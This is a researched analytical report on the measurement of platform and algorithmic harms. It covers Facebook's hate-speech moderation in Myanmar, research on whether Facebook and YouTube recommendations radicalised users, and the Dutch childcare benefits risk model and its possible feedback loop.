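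Facebook's Burmese translation was also poor. Reuters found a post in Burmese that called for killing Muslims. Facebook's software had translated it as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar", so an English-speaking employee who relied on the translation would have had no reason to remove the post.

Moderators also could not just ban the worst words. In 2017 Facebook began removing posts that used *kalar*, an insult for Muslims and people of South Asian descent. But the word also has harmless uses and is part of the Burmese name for chickpeas. In June of that year, the company acknowledged that it had had trouble enforcing the policy. Its software and staff were wrongly flagging posts about food while missing open threats.

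Because it had so few moderators and such poor software, Facebook depended on users to report hate speech, and it often rejected their reports. Many Rohingya told Amnesty International that they had tried to report it. The best-documented case involves the United Nations mission that was investigating the atrocities. Somebody posted that a human rights defender, said to be helping the mission, was a "national traitor", and commenters called for him to be killed. According to its 2018 findings, the mission reported the post four times, and each time Facebook replied that the post did not break its rules. Facebook removed it several weeks later, after the mission contacted someone it knew at the company.

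Wrongly rejecting a report also makes the company's data less accurate. If staff who cannot read a post decide that it is acceptable, the complaint is recorded as a false alarm. Managers who looked only at confirmed violations would have seen little hate speech in Myanmar.

### What the 13%, 52% and 63% measured

In November 2018 Facebook published its proactive detection rate for Myanmar, the share of the hate speech it acted on that it had found before any user reported it. The rate rose from 13% in the last quarter of 2017 to 52% in the second quarter of 2018 and 63% in the third. In the last months of 2017, while the Rohingya were still fleeing, Facebook relied on user reports to find about seven of every eight hateful posts it acted on.

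But the rate says nothing about how much hate speech the company missed, because missed posts are not in the calculation:

proactive detection rate = items found before a report ÷ all items acted on

In the third quarter of 2018 Facebook acted on about 64,000 hateful items. According to its published rate, it found 63% of these itself, or roughly 40,000, and users reported the other 24,000. The rate doesn't measure how much of the hate speech on the site Facebook dealt with. It would be 63% whether there were 80,000 hateful items on the site that quarter, of which Facebook dealt with 80%, or 6.4 million, of which it dealt with 1%.

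The rate can also rise when moderation gets worse. Suppose software finds 500 posts and users successfully report 500 more, for a rate of 50%. If users then stop trusting the reporting button and successful reports fall to 100, the rate rises to 83% even though the company removes 400 fewer posts. There is no evidence that this happened in Myanmar, but the rate alone is not enough to rule it out.

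Facebook's published proactive rate can be far higher than the share of hate speech it acts on. An internal document from July 2019, quoted by Amnesty International, contains the estimate that "we only take action against approximately 2% of the hate speech on the platform". The published worldwide proactive rate was then well over half. To estimate what it was missing in Myanmar, the company would have needed Burmese speakers to count the hateful posts in a random sample, either of all posts or of those people had actually seen. A small team could have done this, since a few thousand posts are enough for a rough estimate.

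### What three investigations could see

The UN Human Rights Council set up its fact-finding mission in March 2017. The mission could read public posts and interview refugees, but Myanmar did not let it into the country and Facebook did not give it figures on the spread of hate speech there. The mission found more than 150 public accounts, pages and groups that regularly spread hatred of Muslims or the Rohingya. It called the role of social media significant and judged that the link between hate speech and acts of violence was "more than circumstantial". It recommended an independent examination of how far Facebook posts had led to violence, which suggests it did not consider its own work enough to answer the question.

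Facebook commissioned the second investigation from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) and published it in November 2018. BSR had better access to the company than the UN mission had, and could interview its staff as well as people in Myanmar, but it was assessing its own client. It concluded that people had used Facebook to incite violence, but that the relationship between posts and offline harm was "not fully understood". When Facebook published the report, it admitted that before 2018 it had done too little to stop people from using its platform to stir up hatred and real-world violence.

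Amnesty International used internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked in 2021, which neither of the others had. It also interviewed ten Rohingya and twelve experts, including former Meta staff. It reached the strongest conclusion of the three, that Meta's algorithms had "proactively amplified" incitement and that the company had substantially contributed to the abuses. Meta declined to respond to the allegations before publication. The documents quoted in Amnesty's main findings mostly describe how Facebook worked in general, and several date from 2019, so they are indirect evidence about Myanmar in 2017.

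### Hosting, amplifying and causing

People often say that Facebook "fuelled" the genocide, a word that covers three separate claims with very different amounts of evidence behind them.

People used Facebook to incite violence in Myanmar, as its owner, Meta, admits. Reuters and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, collected over 1,000 examples of posts, comments and images attacking the Rohingya and other Muslims, some of which had been up since 2012. In November 2026 the International Court of Justice ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. It described a network of 43 Facebook pages that the army ran or was linked to. Brett Solomon's *The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar's Genocide. What About Facebook?* (2026) reports that 36 of them published more than 10,000 items of hate speech between July and December 2017. The court found that the posts encouraged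 violence and hatred but, by 14 votes to one, did not find that they met the legal test for direct and public incitement to genocide.

The evidence that ranking amplified the hatred is good but indirect. A formula that rewards reactions favours posts that provoke strong ones, and a former employee wrote internally in 2019 that virality, recommendations and optimising for engagement were "a significant part of why these types of speech flourish". The sticker story also supports this explanation, but there is no direct measurement from Myanmar. Only Meta could have run the ideal test, which would compare how many people saw hateful posts under Facebook's ranking with how many would have seen them in a feed ordered by date.

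Outsiders can't easily separate the effect of Facebook's ranking from that of the army's own efforts. The New York Times reported in 2018 that hundreds of military personnel had run fake accounts and celebrity pages, and had timed their posts for when most people were online. The army commander's office had about 2.9 million followers, many of whom would have seen its posts under any system. Interactions in a group of nationalist supporters rose by 200% on 24 and 25 August 2017. But Rohingya militants attacked police and army posts on the 25th, so users would have had more to react to regardless of the ranking.

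The hardest question is whether the amplification caused violence. The clearest case is Mandalay, where a riot followed a specific false post within about a day. The link is less clear for the atrocities of 2017, because an army with a chain of command carried them out after decades of official persecution, and it could have given the same orders without Facebook. Victoire Rio, a researcher who worked with groups in Myanmar, thinks that the events are difficult to tie to individual posts but that years of propaganda on Facebook helped create public support for the crackdown. This seems the most plausible way the amplification contributed to the violence. Propaganda could also have made soldiers more brutal and civilians more willing to join in, as some did.

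Amnesty International supports the causal claim with a study of Rwanda, which found 65% to 77% more killings in villages that could receive a propaganda radio station than in villages that could not. The study shows that mass media can increase this kind of violence, but nobody appears to have made a similar comparison for Facebook in Rakhine. It also measures the effect of the broadcasts themselves, which is equivalent to the effect of the posts on Facebook. The effect of ranking would be some unknown part of that.

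The International Court of Justice similarly found that the army's hate speech as a whole, together with discriminatory laws, "created an atmosphere that was conducive to the violence". It made no finding about Facebook's ranking or about Meta, which was not a party to the case. Meta has not conceded that its ranking amplified the hatred or caused any of the violence, and it contests liability in court.

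### Detection in Burmese since 2018

In March 2022 the campaign group Global Witness tested whether Facebook could now detect hate speech against the Rohingya. It submitted eight advertisements in Burmese containing real examples of such speech from the UN mission's report. Facebook approved all eight, and Global Witness withdrew them before they ran. The test should have been easy, because the examples came from a well-known report on Facebook's failure in Myanmar and the company reviews advertisements before they run. However, eight advertisements is a small sample, and the software that checks advertisements may differ from the software that checks ordinary posts.

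More recent evidence comes from monitoring rather than tests. The Burma Human Rights Network documents hateful posts every month, and in August 2026 it recorded a fabricated Facebook video that portrayed the Rohingya as part of a plot to seize Rakhine, according to New Mandala's *Online hate endangers the Rohingya as ICJ rules* (2026). These records show that some hateful posts get through, but like Facebook's proactive rate, they can't show what share the company catches. The problem has also spread to countries where Rohingya refugees live. In October 2026, attackers targeted a Rohingya settlement in Johor, Malaysia, after two clips went viral on Facebook. Police believe the clips triggered the attack.

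Meta announced in January 2025 that it would generally wait for a user report before acting on less severe breaches of its rules. It still searches for the most serious violations, which should include open calls to kill. But much of the propaganda in Myanmar consisted of rumours and insults that prepared people for such calls, and Meta could easily class these as less severe. Relying on user reports worked badly in Myanmar. On the day before the court's ruling, the Myanmar Internet Project was still asking, in *Ahead of the ICJ Judgement* (2026), for stronger moderation in Burmese and the country's minority languages.

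### Rohingya claims against Meta

Rohingya refugees have sought compensation from Meta, so far without success. Refugee groups in Bangladesh asked it to pay for a $1 million education project in the camps. Meta refused in February 2021, saying it "doesn't directly engage in philanthropic activities", although the refugees were asking for a remedy rather than a gift. They then complained under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, and the complaint was still under consideration in September 2022. Lawyers began civil proceedings in Britain and the United States in December 2021.

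The American case has gone furthest. Two women allege that Meta's algorithms contributed to the destruction of their villages. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, they also allege that the company arranged for phones to come with the app and adjusted its ranking to "boost" negative content for advertising revenue. A district judge dismissed the original complaint but let the plaintiff file a stronger one, as MediaPost's *Judge Dismisses Complaint Against Facebook Over Rohingya Genocide* reported. The revised complaint also failed.

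On 28 April 2026 a federal appeals court refused to revive the case (MediaPost, *Court Won't Revive Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide*). The court relied on Section 230, an American law that generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. Daily Journal's *9th Circuit judges question scope of Section 230 protections* (2026) explains that the court held that this protection covers recommending other people's posts as well as hosting them, though the judges were concerned about how far the law reaches. Eric Goldman, in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, notes that the district court had not mentioned Section 230 when it dismissed the complaint. The women asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Meta opposed the request in June, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*.

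Under the appeals court's reading of the law, the difference between hosting and amplifying posts does not matter in this case, though it is central to judging what Facebook did. The courts dismissed the complaint before trial, so they never tested the allegation about "boosting" against Meta's internal records. Those records are probably the only way to find out how many people saw the army's posts because of the ranking.

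## Did recommendations on Facebook and YouTube radicalise users?

In 2016 research on political groups in Germany, Facebook staff wrote that "our recommendation systems grow the problem". They reported that 64% of all joins to extremist groups were due to Facebook's recommendation tools, a figure critics have quoted ever since. Radicalising people means making them readier to support conflict, and sometimes violence, against another group. Joining a Facebook group or watching a video may be a step towards that, but neither proves that someone has been radicalised.

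### The 64% figure

The public learned of the figure more than three years later, in May 2020, from the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020). The presentation named Monica Lee, a Facebook sociologist, as its author. She had found extremist content thriving in more than a third of large German political groups. Most of these groups were private or secret, so outsiders could not have made the same count.

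Most of the joins came through two features that suggest groups, "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover". Facebook apparently counted a join as due to its tools when somebody clicked on a suggestion, but some of those people might have joined anyway. Suppose 100 people join an extremist group, 64 of them through a suggestion. If 40 of those 64 would otherwise have joined through a search or a friend, the recommendations caused only 24 of the joins.

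The figure for ordinary groups would also help. If suggestions produced 64% of joins to gardening groups too, the tools were promoting groups in general rather than favouring extremist ones, though they would still have helped extremist groups grow. Facebook could have measured the effect by hiding group suggestions from randomly chosen users and counting how many joined extremist groups anyway.

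Facebook followed up on the research. During 2017 and 2018, a task force called Common Ground and several new "Integrity Teams" looked for ways to make the site less divisive. One idea was to suggest a wider range of groups to users. Another, called Sparing Sharing, would have reduced the spread of posts favoured by hyperactive users, who were far more partisan than average. Common Ground warned that some of its proposals were "antigrowth".

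Joel Kaplan, Facebook's head of policy, objected that Sparing Sharing could hurt publishers with enthusiastic followers. According to people briefed on the meeting, Mark Zuckerberg approved it but cut its weighting by 80%, and asked staff not to bring him anything like it again. Common Ground later disbanded. Kaplan told the reporters that he had approved some changes and had wanted the company to vet the others more rigorously. Facebook would not say how it had dealt with the problem described in the 2016 presentation, but said it was "not the same company today".

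### Carol's journey to QAnon

In July 2019 a Facebook researcher set up an account for Carol Smith, a fictional 41-year-old conservative mother in North Carolina. The account followed a few mainstream pages, including those of Fox News and Donald Trump. The internal report was called "Carol's Journey to QAnon", after the conspiracy theory that Trump was fighting a secret ring of powerful child abusers. According to VICE's *Facebook Knew It Was Fueling QAnon*, Facebook's recommendations became polarising within a day and included conspiracy theories within two. The first QAnon recommendation came in less than a week. Karen Kornbluh (2021) of the German Marshall Fund told a Senate committee in her *Written Testimony* that within three weeks Facebook had also recommended an account associated with the Three Percenters, a militia group.

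The same researcher ran a similar test with a left-leaning account. Ryan Mac, a New York Times reporter who read both reports, said in WNYC Studios' *The Role Facebook Played in the Attack on the U.S. Capitol* that Facebook suggested pages that spread misinformation, such as old news stories presented as new. But he saw no sign that the site had led the account to a conspiracy theory.

Carol's account is good evidence of what Facebook was offering to new users with her interests, but much weaker evidence of what happened to real people. A new account has no friends or history, so the few pages it follows probably have an unusually strong influence on its recommendations. Because Carol was fictional, the test also couldn't show whether the suggestions would change a real user's beliefs, and a real user might have ignored them. The test was still an excellent form of monitoring because it was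 cheap, took a few weeks, and let staff see the problem without waiting for users to be harmed.

Facebook took much longer to act on it. On 19 August 2020 it stopped recommending QAnon groups and pages, and removed those that discussed potential violence. On 6 October it banned all groups and pages representing QAnon, according to Facebook's *An Update to How We Address Movements and Organizations Tied to Violence* (2020). By the end of November it had removed about 9,800 groups under the policy. If we date recognition to the July 2019 test, the response lag was 13 months for recommendations and 15 for the ban. An employee who left in late 2020 complained in a farewell post that staff had known "for over a year" how quickly recommendations could lead users to conspiracy groups.

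The delay arose partly because most moderation targeted posts that broke a rule, and much QAnon material broke none. An internal report quoted by VICE states that Facebook's policies "don't fully cover harms". Facebook could still have left the QAnon groups up in 2019 and stopped recommending them, as it did in 2020.

These groups also grew through users' invitations, as well as Facebook's suggestions. One QAnon supporter sent more than 377,000 group invitations in under five months. Before the 2020 election, Facebook limited each user to 100 invitations a day, but it later removed the limit because groups were growing more slowly. In the groups of Stop the Steal, the movement to overturn that election, 0.3% of members sent 30% of the invitations, according to Kornbluh. Someone invited by a friend might have joined without any recommendation from the software.

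By August 2020, harmful content on Facebook extended well beyond QAnon. That month, the company's data scientists told executives that misinformation and calls to violence filled most of the top US political groups, according to a Wall Street Journal article that the House of Representatives put into its record in 2023. One group with 58,000 members had "enthusiastic calls for violence every day".

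### Facebook's reply, and a check on it

The public learned of Carol's account in October 2021, 27 months after the test. Frances Haugen, the former employee who leaked the documents, had described it in a complaint to the US financial regulator, which CBS News published in *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*. Facebook told CBS that those who broke the law and the leaders who incited them were responsible for the attack on the US Capitol. It also said that polarization had been growing in the United States for decades before social media existed, and was falling in some countries where Facebook use had increased. This is a reasonable objection to blaming Facebook for polarization as a whole, but it does not address whether the company should have been suggesting QAnon groups to new users.

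Facebook told NBC News that the test was "a study of a hypothetical user" and that it had since made many changes, including no longer recommending political groups. The Markup, a news organisation, had been checking whether those recommendations had stopped, using a panel of real users who let it record what Facebook showed them. Its *Inside The Facebook Papers* (2021) reports that the recommendations continued after Facebook told Congress they would stop, and that Trump voters on the panel received the most partisan ones.

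Haugen's documents later showed why Facebook was still recommending political groups. Facebook classed a group as political by its last seven days of posts, so a group that avoided politics for a week became eligible for recommendation again. Some servers and phones also kept old lists of suggestions for a day or two. Facebook began investigating on the day The Markup published its first findings, in January 2021, but the panel was still receiving suggestions for political groups six months later. Facebook replied that these were at most 0.2% of the groups recommended to the panel. Facebook had believed the safeguard was working, and outsiders found the fault using their own data.

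### Four ways of studying YouTube

No comparable internal research from YouTube has leaked, so almost all the evidence comes from outside the company. YouTube has said that recommendations account for 70% of the time people spend watching. In 2019 it changed its recommendations to reduce the spread of what it calls borderline content, which comes close to breaking its rules.

In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) tracked users through their comments. They collected more than 72 million comments on 330,925 videos and sorted the political channels into communities. The most extreme, the Alt-right, includes white supremacists. The Alt-lite rejects white supremacy but often flirts with its ideas. The Intellectual Dark Web is a loose set of academics and podcast hosts who discuss subjects such as race and IQ.

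The researchers tracked people who had commented only on videos from the two milder communities in 2017. About 12% of those they could still follow later commented on an Alt-right video, compared with around 5% for people who had commented only on ordinary media channels. Roughly 40% of the Alt-right's commenters in 2018 had earlier commented only on videos from the milder communities.

The comments are evidence that people moved towards more extreme channels, but they don't show why. Someone whose views were hardening because of friends, events or other websites would leave the same pattern of comments. To examine the algorithm, the researchers collected over two million recommendations between May and July 2019 and simulated a user who clicked on them at random. Starting from an Alt-lite channel, the simulated user reached an Alt-right channel within five clicks about 4% of the time when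 following suggested channels, but only about 0.05% of the time when following suggested videos. The simulation left out personalisation, so the rates for real users could have been quite different.

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) analysed the desktop browsing of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019. Regular viewers of far-right channels were about 0.05% of users, a share that did not grow, although far-right videos' share of viewing time rose from 0.17% to 0.30%. If recommendations were pulling people towards the far right, far-right videos should have become more common later in a session and in longer sessions, but they did not. The far-right audience was also about three times as likely as the average user to visit far-right sites outside YouTube, which suggests that many of them were looking for such material.

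About 36% of views of far-right videos came directly after another YouTube video, and 41% came from an outside website. A further 8% came from the YouTube homepage, which also shows recommendations, so up to about 44% of the views could have followed a recommendation. For mainstream left-leaning channels, the figure was about 51%. YouTube's recommendations may therefore have prompted much of the far-right viewing without favouring it over other political content. The browsing records didn't include recommendations that people ignored or videos watched on phones.

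*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,181 Americans and used a browser extension to record what YouTube recommended to them and what they watched between July and December 2020. Only 6% watched anything from an extremist channel, and 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on such channels. Participants who had scored high on hostile sexism two years earlier watched these channels far more than others did.

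The researchers also defined the popular idea of a "rabbit hole" as a viewer following a recommendation to a more extreme kind of channel than the one they were watching, without subscribing to that channel or any other of its kind. This happened in 0.01% of video visits and to 3% of participants. The figure for extremist channels alone was 1% of participants.

These rates are low, but YouTube has 250 million US users, and one per cent of them would be 2.5 million people. That estimate is very rough because it rests on about a dozen participants. Chen and colleagues call their figures a lower bound, and note that the people most open to extremism may already have been radicalised before 2019.

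### The counterfactual bots

None of these studies shows what the same person would have watched without recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to supply that comparison with automated accounts. For each of 125 real viewing histories, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the real person's next 60 videos, while the other three only followed recommendations. Of those three, one always took the top suggestion beside the video, one picked at random from those suggestions, and one picked at random from the homepage.

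The researchers scored each video for partisanship and subtracted:

effect of the user's own preference = partisanship of the real user's videos − partisanship of the recommended videos

The result was positive for all three kinds of recommendation, whereas it would have been negative if the algorithm were pushing people towards extremes. It was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos and small for people with centrist histories. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right suggestions essentially disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 views but lasted longer on the homepage.

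This is the best causal evidence about YouTube, but it answers a narrower question than whether YouTube radicalises people. The bots started from the viewing histories of people who already watched a lot of far-right material or almost none. Earlier recommendations may have led some of the heavy viewers to that material, but the experiment would count their habit as their own preference. The histories date from October 2021 to December 2022, well after YouTube's changes.

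### Why the YouTube studies disagree

Some of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what each study could observe.

| Study | Period | Recommendations | Viewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horta Ribeiro and colleagues | Comments from 2006; recommendations from mid-2019 | Yes, but not personalised | No, only comments |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues, browsing records | 2016 to 2019 | No | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | July to December 2020 | Yes | Yes |
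| Hosseinmardi and colleagues, bots | Histories from 2021 and 2022 | Yes, as shown to bots | Yes, from real histories |

A recommendation also matters only if somebody follows it. In one audit with simulated users, problematic videos made up at most 2.5% of recommendations, yet more than 36% of the users encountered at least one. A researcher who counts exposure will report a much bigger problem than one who counts what people watch, though both counts can be accurate.

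Averaging the four results would be misleading because they also cover different years. Since 2019, YouTube's recommendations have probably not radicalised people on a large scale, though they may have affected a small number. For earlier years, the browsing records are evidence against a strong general effect, but they cannot rule out a strong effect on a few thousand people. YouTube said its changes halved the viewing of borderline content that came from recommendations, which suggests that the earlier system was worse. However, the company did not publish the totals, and Chen and colleagues point out that nobody had independently checked the claim.

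### Experiments on feeds

Later experiments measured opinions as well as viewing. In one series, researchers built a video site resembling YouTube and randomly gave people balanced or slanted recommendations. Across three experiments with 7,851 participants, the slant changed what people chose to watch but had little effect on their policy views. The University of Pennsylvania's summary, *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, limits the conclusion to the issues and setting studied. The exposure was also short, whereas people feared the effects of watching YouTube for months.

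Experiments on real social media feeds have produced mixed results. For three months around the 2020 US election, Meta let academics replace the usual ranking with a feed in date order for randomly chosen users. The experiment, published in *Science* in 2023, covered about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. Users of the date-ordered feed spent less time on the platforms, but their polarisation on issues and their dislike of the other party did not change significantly. A companion experiment in *Nature* cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third and also found no measurable effect on attitudes. Facebook had emergency measures against misinformation in place around the election, so its usual feed may have contained less of it than at other times.

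On X, two experiments found effects. In the first, published in *Science* in 2025, researchers used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 campaign. They did not need X's cooperation. Showing people more or fewer posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or support for undemocratic practices shifted their feelings about the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. The change was small, but the treatment was very short.

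The second, published in *Nature* in 2026, assigned nearly 5,000 American users to X's algorithmic feed or a date-ordered one for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on made users' opinions more conservative. For example, they became roughly five percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise. Switching it off did not reverse the change, probably because users kept following the conservative activists the algorithm had shown them. The Facebook and Instagram experiment only switched the ranking off, so it would have missed any effects that persisted through the accounts people followed.

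These experiments measured attitudes and hostility between ordinary partisans. None could show whether a feed turns people into violent extremists, because that outcome is too rare, a problem that also limits trials before release. Even if an algorithm doubled a risk of one in 10,000, a trial with 10,000 people in each group would be expected to find one extremist in one group and two in the other, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

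### Lost recommendations and Europe's data access rules

Only a company can see what its software recommended to each user, or withhold recommendations from a million users chosen at random. Outsiders can collect today's recommendations but not those of 2017. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues noted in 2019 that they could not obtain YouTube's past recommendations, and that YouTube could have promoted Alt-right videos more widely before they began collecting. Public concern was greatest about the years for which outsiders have the least data. Unless YouTube kept its records and releases them, researchers will not be able to measure how its recommendations affected people in those years.

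Kornbluh argued in 2021 that nobody should need a whistleblower to get such data, and asked for the equivalent of a flight recorder. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to providing one. It requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, YouTube and X, to let qualifying researchers study public data such as posts and view counts.

Researchers can also apply for internal data. A national regulator (Ireland's, for these three companies) checks that the applicants are independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure and are studying a systemic risk in the EU. It can then require the platform to hand over the data. The detailed rules give examples of what researchers may request, including the records that the YouTube studies lacked: what individual users were shown, the data behind personalised recommendations and the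 results of A/B tests.

Platforms have been slow to give researchers access even to public data. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made this access too burdensome. That December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. A procedure for requesting internal data opened on 29 October 2025, but it is unclear how much researchers had received through it by late 2026.

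A researcher could use Article 40 to ask Meta for the results of internal tests like Carol's, if the subject was a risk in Europe. The German groups in the 2016 presentation would have qualified. Researchers cannot use Article 40 to order a new experiment or to recover recommendations that a company has deleted.

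## The Dutch childcare benefits risk model

The three remaining cases concern automated decision tools. From 2013 to 2019 the Dutch tax administration used a self-learning model to choose which applications for childcare and rent benefits officials should check. The model was part of a much larger scandal, in which the authorities wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded back money that many could not repay. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, after more than a decade of warnings.

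### How the model selected applications

About 583,000 Dutch households receive childcare benefit, which covers part of the cost of a nursery or childminder. The benefits office, then a department of the tax administration, paid it in advance, based on what parents expected to earn and how much care they expected to use. Parents had to report any changes.

The government explained the model in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to the lower house of parliament from Alexandra van Huffelen, then the minister responsible for benefits. Each month, before payments went out, the model gave each application a risk score between 0 and 1, using several dozen indicators such as income, benefit debts, the number of children and the distance between home and nursery. The model learned from applications that officials had already judged correct or incorrect,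 and gave the most weight to the indicators that best separated the two. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2.

Officials received the applications with the highest scores and checked as many as they had time for. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), a report by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gives the number they received as 100. If they checked 100 every month the model was in use, it led to about 8,000 checks on childcare applications, some of them on the same families.

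The officials saw neither the score nor the reasons for it. They checked the application against the legal requirements and, if something looked wrong, asked the parent for documents. Payment on a new application could be delayed for months. Parents already on the benefit kept receiving the old amount, but any increase was delayed.

Hiding the score prevented a high number from swaying the official, but it also meant the official could not spot a bad reason for the selection or tell the parent which detail had looked suspicious. Parents who asked what was wrong with their application often got no answer, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021).

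### How a small error became a demand for the whole sum

The benefits office meant the model to prevent large repayments by catching errors early, but the recovery rules often caused them. Officials read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who broke one condition lost the right to the entire benefit. Amnesty International gives the examples of a missing signature on a childcare contract and a late or incomplete payment of the parent's own contribution.

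Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,000, of which the benefit covers €10,800, and the parent pays only €1,100 of the remaining €1,200. Under a proportionate rule, the parent might have to repay about €100, but under the all-or-nothing rule the office demanded the full €10,800 at once. The sum could be far larger for several children over several years. In a 2024 Tweede Kamer debate, a member of a parliamentary inquiry gave the example of a letter demanding €125,000 within a short time. Parents could also lose benefits because the office had failed to record their documents properly.

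The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted the all-or-nothing reading for years, until October 2019. Under milder rules, a false positive from the model would have meant a delay and some paperwork for most parents.

### What the scandal included besides the model

The scandal began before the model existed. The Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of that parliamentary inquiry, places the first large recoveries between 2008 and 2010. An internal document from 2009 describes a spreadsheet of people whose benefits the office had blocked, some only on suspicion. The list was out of date, so a parent could send in the missing information and still receive nothing.

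From 2010 the office also singled out anyone who received more than €20,000 a year in benefits. It had borrowed this rule, known as "high benefit, high risk", from the collection of sales tax. Because parents with the lowest incomes receive the highest childcare benefits, the rule led officials to the poorest families.

The tax administration also searched for fraud manually. In 2013 it set up a team, known as CAF, to investigate organised fraud, often by childcare agencies. Nextens, a tax news service, reports that a nursery in Almere complained after half of its parents, nearly all of them of foreign origin, lost their benefit. In 2014 investigators requested data on 6,047 applicants in a case targeting Ghanaian nationals and on 363 in a case targeting Bulgarians.

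Officials added the model's risk scores to tips about possible fraud, and a screening team could pass these tips on to CAF investigators. The government told parliament in December 2021 that CAF investigations of benefits had not used the model, and corrected this statement four months later.

Estimates of how many families each part affected count different things.

| Part | Number | What it counts |
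|---|---|---|
| Risk model | About 8,000, at 100 a month | Checks on childcare applications, whether or not they did harm |
| Manual fraud hunts | 232 | Families in the one case that the national ombudsman examined in 2017 |
| Manual fraud hunts | 6,410 | Applicants whose data investigators requested in the Ghanaian and Bulgarian cases |
| Whole scandal | Roughly 40,000 | Parents the government had recognised as victims by 2025, of nearly 70,000 who applied |

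The last figure may be too high. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, in which seven people who had worked closely on the assessments said the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. If they are right, the official total could be about twice the true number of victims among those who applied, though some real victims may never have applied.

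The number of families the model harmed is even harder to establish. The finance ministry did not give the inquiry the results of the monthly runs, so the inquiry could not reconstruct how the model had worked in practice.

### Nationality as a risk factor

One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The model counted people with both Dutch and another nationality as Dutch, and it did not distinguish between foreign nationalities. Second nationalities did appear in the tax administration's files and fraud searches, which is probably why some accounts wrongly describe them as an input to the model.

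Not having Dutch nationality raised a person's risk score, but only a combination of indicators could make the score high. On the model's scorecard for May 2018, one answer on nationality was worth 8 points and the other minus 1. The 8 points presumably applied to people without Dutch nationality.

The office included nationality in the model for two reasons. Criminals had recently brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands to claim benefits in their names, and staff had found more mistakes in applications from foreigners, who sometimes struggled with the forms. Trouble with the forms might have justified offering foreign applicants help, but the model made them more likely to face a check that could delay their money.

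Nationality has some bearing on entitlement, because a foreign applicant must be living in the country lawfully, but the indicator did not measure lawful residence. The data protection authority said the office could have combined nationality with residence status, which would have been more informative about entitlement and treated fewer lawful residents as a risk. It therefore found the indicator discriminatory. In 2021 it fined the finance minister €2.75 million for this and two other misuses of nationality data.

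The authority did not find enough evidence of racial discrimination, while Amnesty International calls the model racial profiling. They disagree partly about definitions, since the authority reasoned that the office held no data on race or ethnicity. The Tweede Kamer inquiry describes another indicator, the age of an applicant's citizen number. Most people born in the country get a number at birth, so a number issued much later identifies an immigrant. This indicator could raise the scores of naturalised citizens, who counted as Dutch on the nationality question. It makes Amnesty's view more plausible and shows why deleting nationality from a model may not remove information about a person's origin. In 2022 the government acknowledged institutional racism in the tax administration.

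Income and family situation mattered at least as much as nationality. In the highest group under the "high benefit, high risk" rule, 21% of applicants were not Dutch nationals, compared with 4.5% of other applicants. But 82% had a family income below €20,000, compared with 7%, and 87% were single, compared with 14%. The letter to the Tweede Kamer acknowledges a similar pattern among the model's 1,000 highest scores. It attributes part of the pattern to the larger benefits that poor families receive, but does not rule out bias.

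### The feedback loop

When a model is trained on past investigations, patterns in whom investigators chose to check can look like differences in how applicants behave. Suppose two groups, A and B, each send in 10,000 applications, and 5% of each group's applications contain an error. Officials check more applications from group A, perhaps because of an old fraud case, but choose them at random within each group.

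| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Applications with an error | 500 | 500 |
| Applications checked | 1,000 | 200 |
| Errors found | 50 | 10 |
| Errors found per 1,000 applications | 5 | 1 |

The loop then runs as follows:

1. Officials find 50 errors in group A and 10 in group B. The other 940 errors stay hidden because nobody checks those applications.
2. A model trained on these results treats every unchecked application as correct, so group A appears five times as risky as group B.
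3. The model ranks group A first. Officials have time for 1,200 checks and spend all of them on group A.
4. They find 60 errors in group A and none in group B. The new data seem to confirm that the model was right.

The second step is wrong. Officials found errors in 5% of the applications they checked in each group, so these figures would not lead a model trained only on checked applications to rate group A as riskier.

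The Dutch model was closer to this safer design. It was trained on applications that officials had judged correct as well as incorrect ones, and some of these applications had been selected at random, a remedy discussed in a later section. The weight of nationality also fell over the years as the model received more correct applications from foreigners, whereas a runaway feedback loop would have increased it.

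But a weaker form of the loop was still possible. The first examples came mainly from applications that officials had picked for manual review, and later ones included applications the model had selected. If officials had looked mainly at the most doubtful applications from one group and a more ordinary mix from another, the two groups' error rates would not be comparable. Officials could also see an applicant's nationality during a check, and some may have checked foreigners' documents more closely. No direct evidence shows how much either problem distorted the model.

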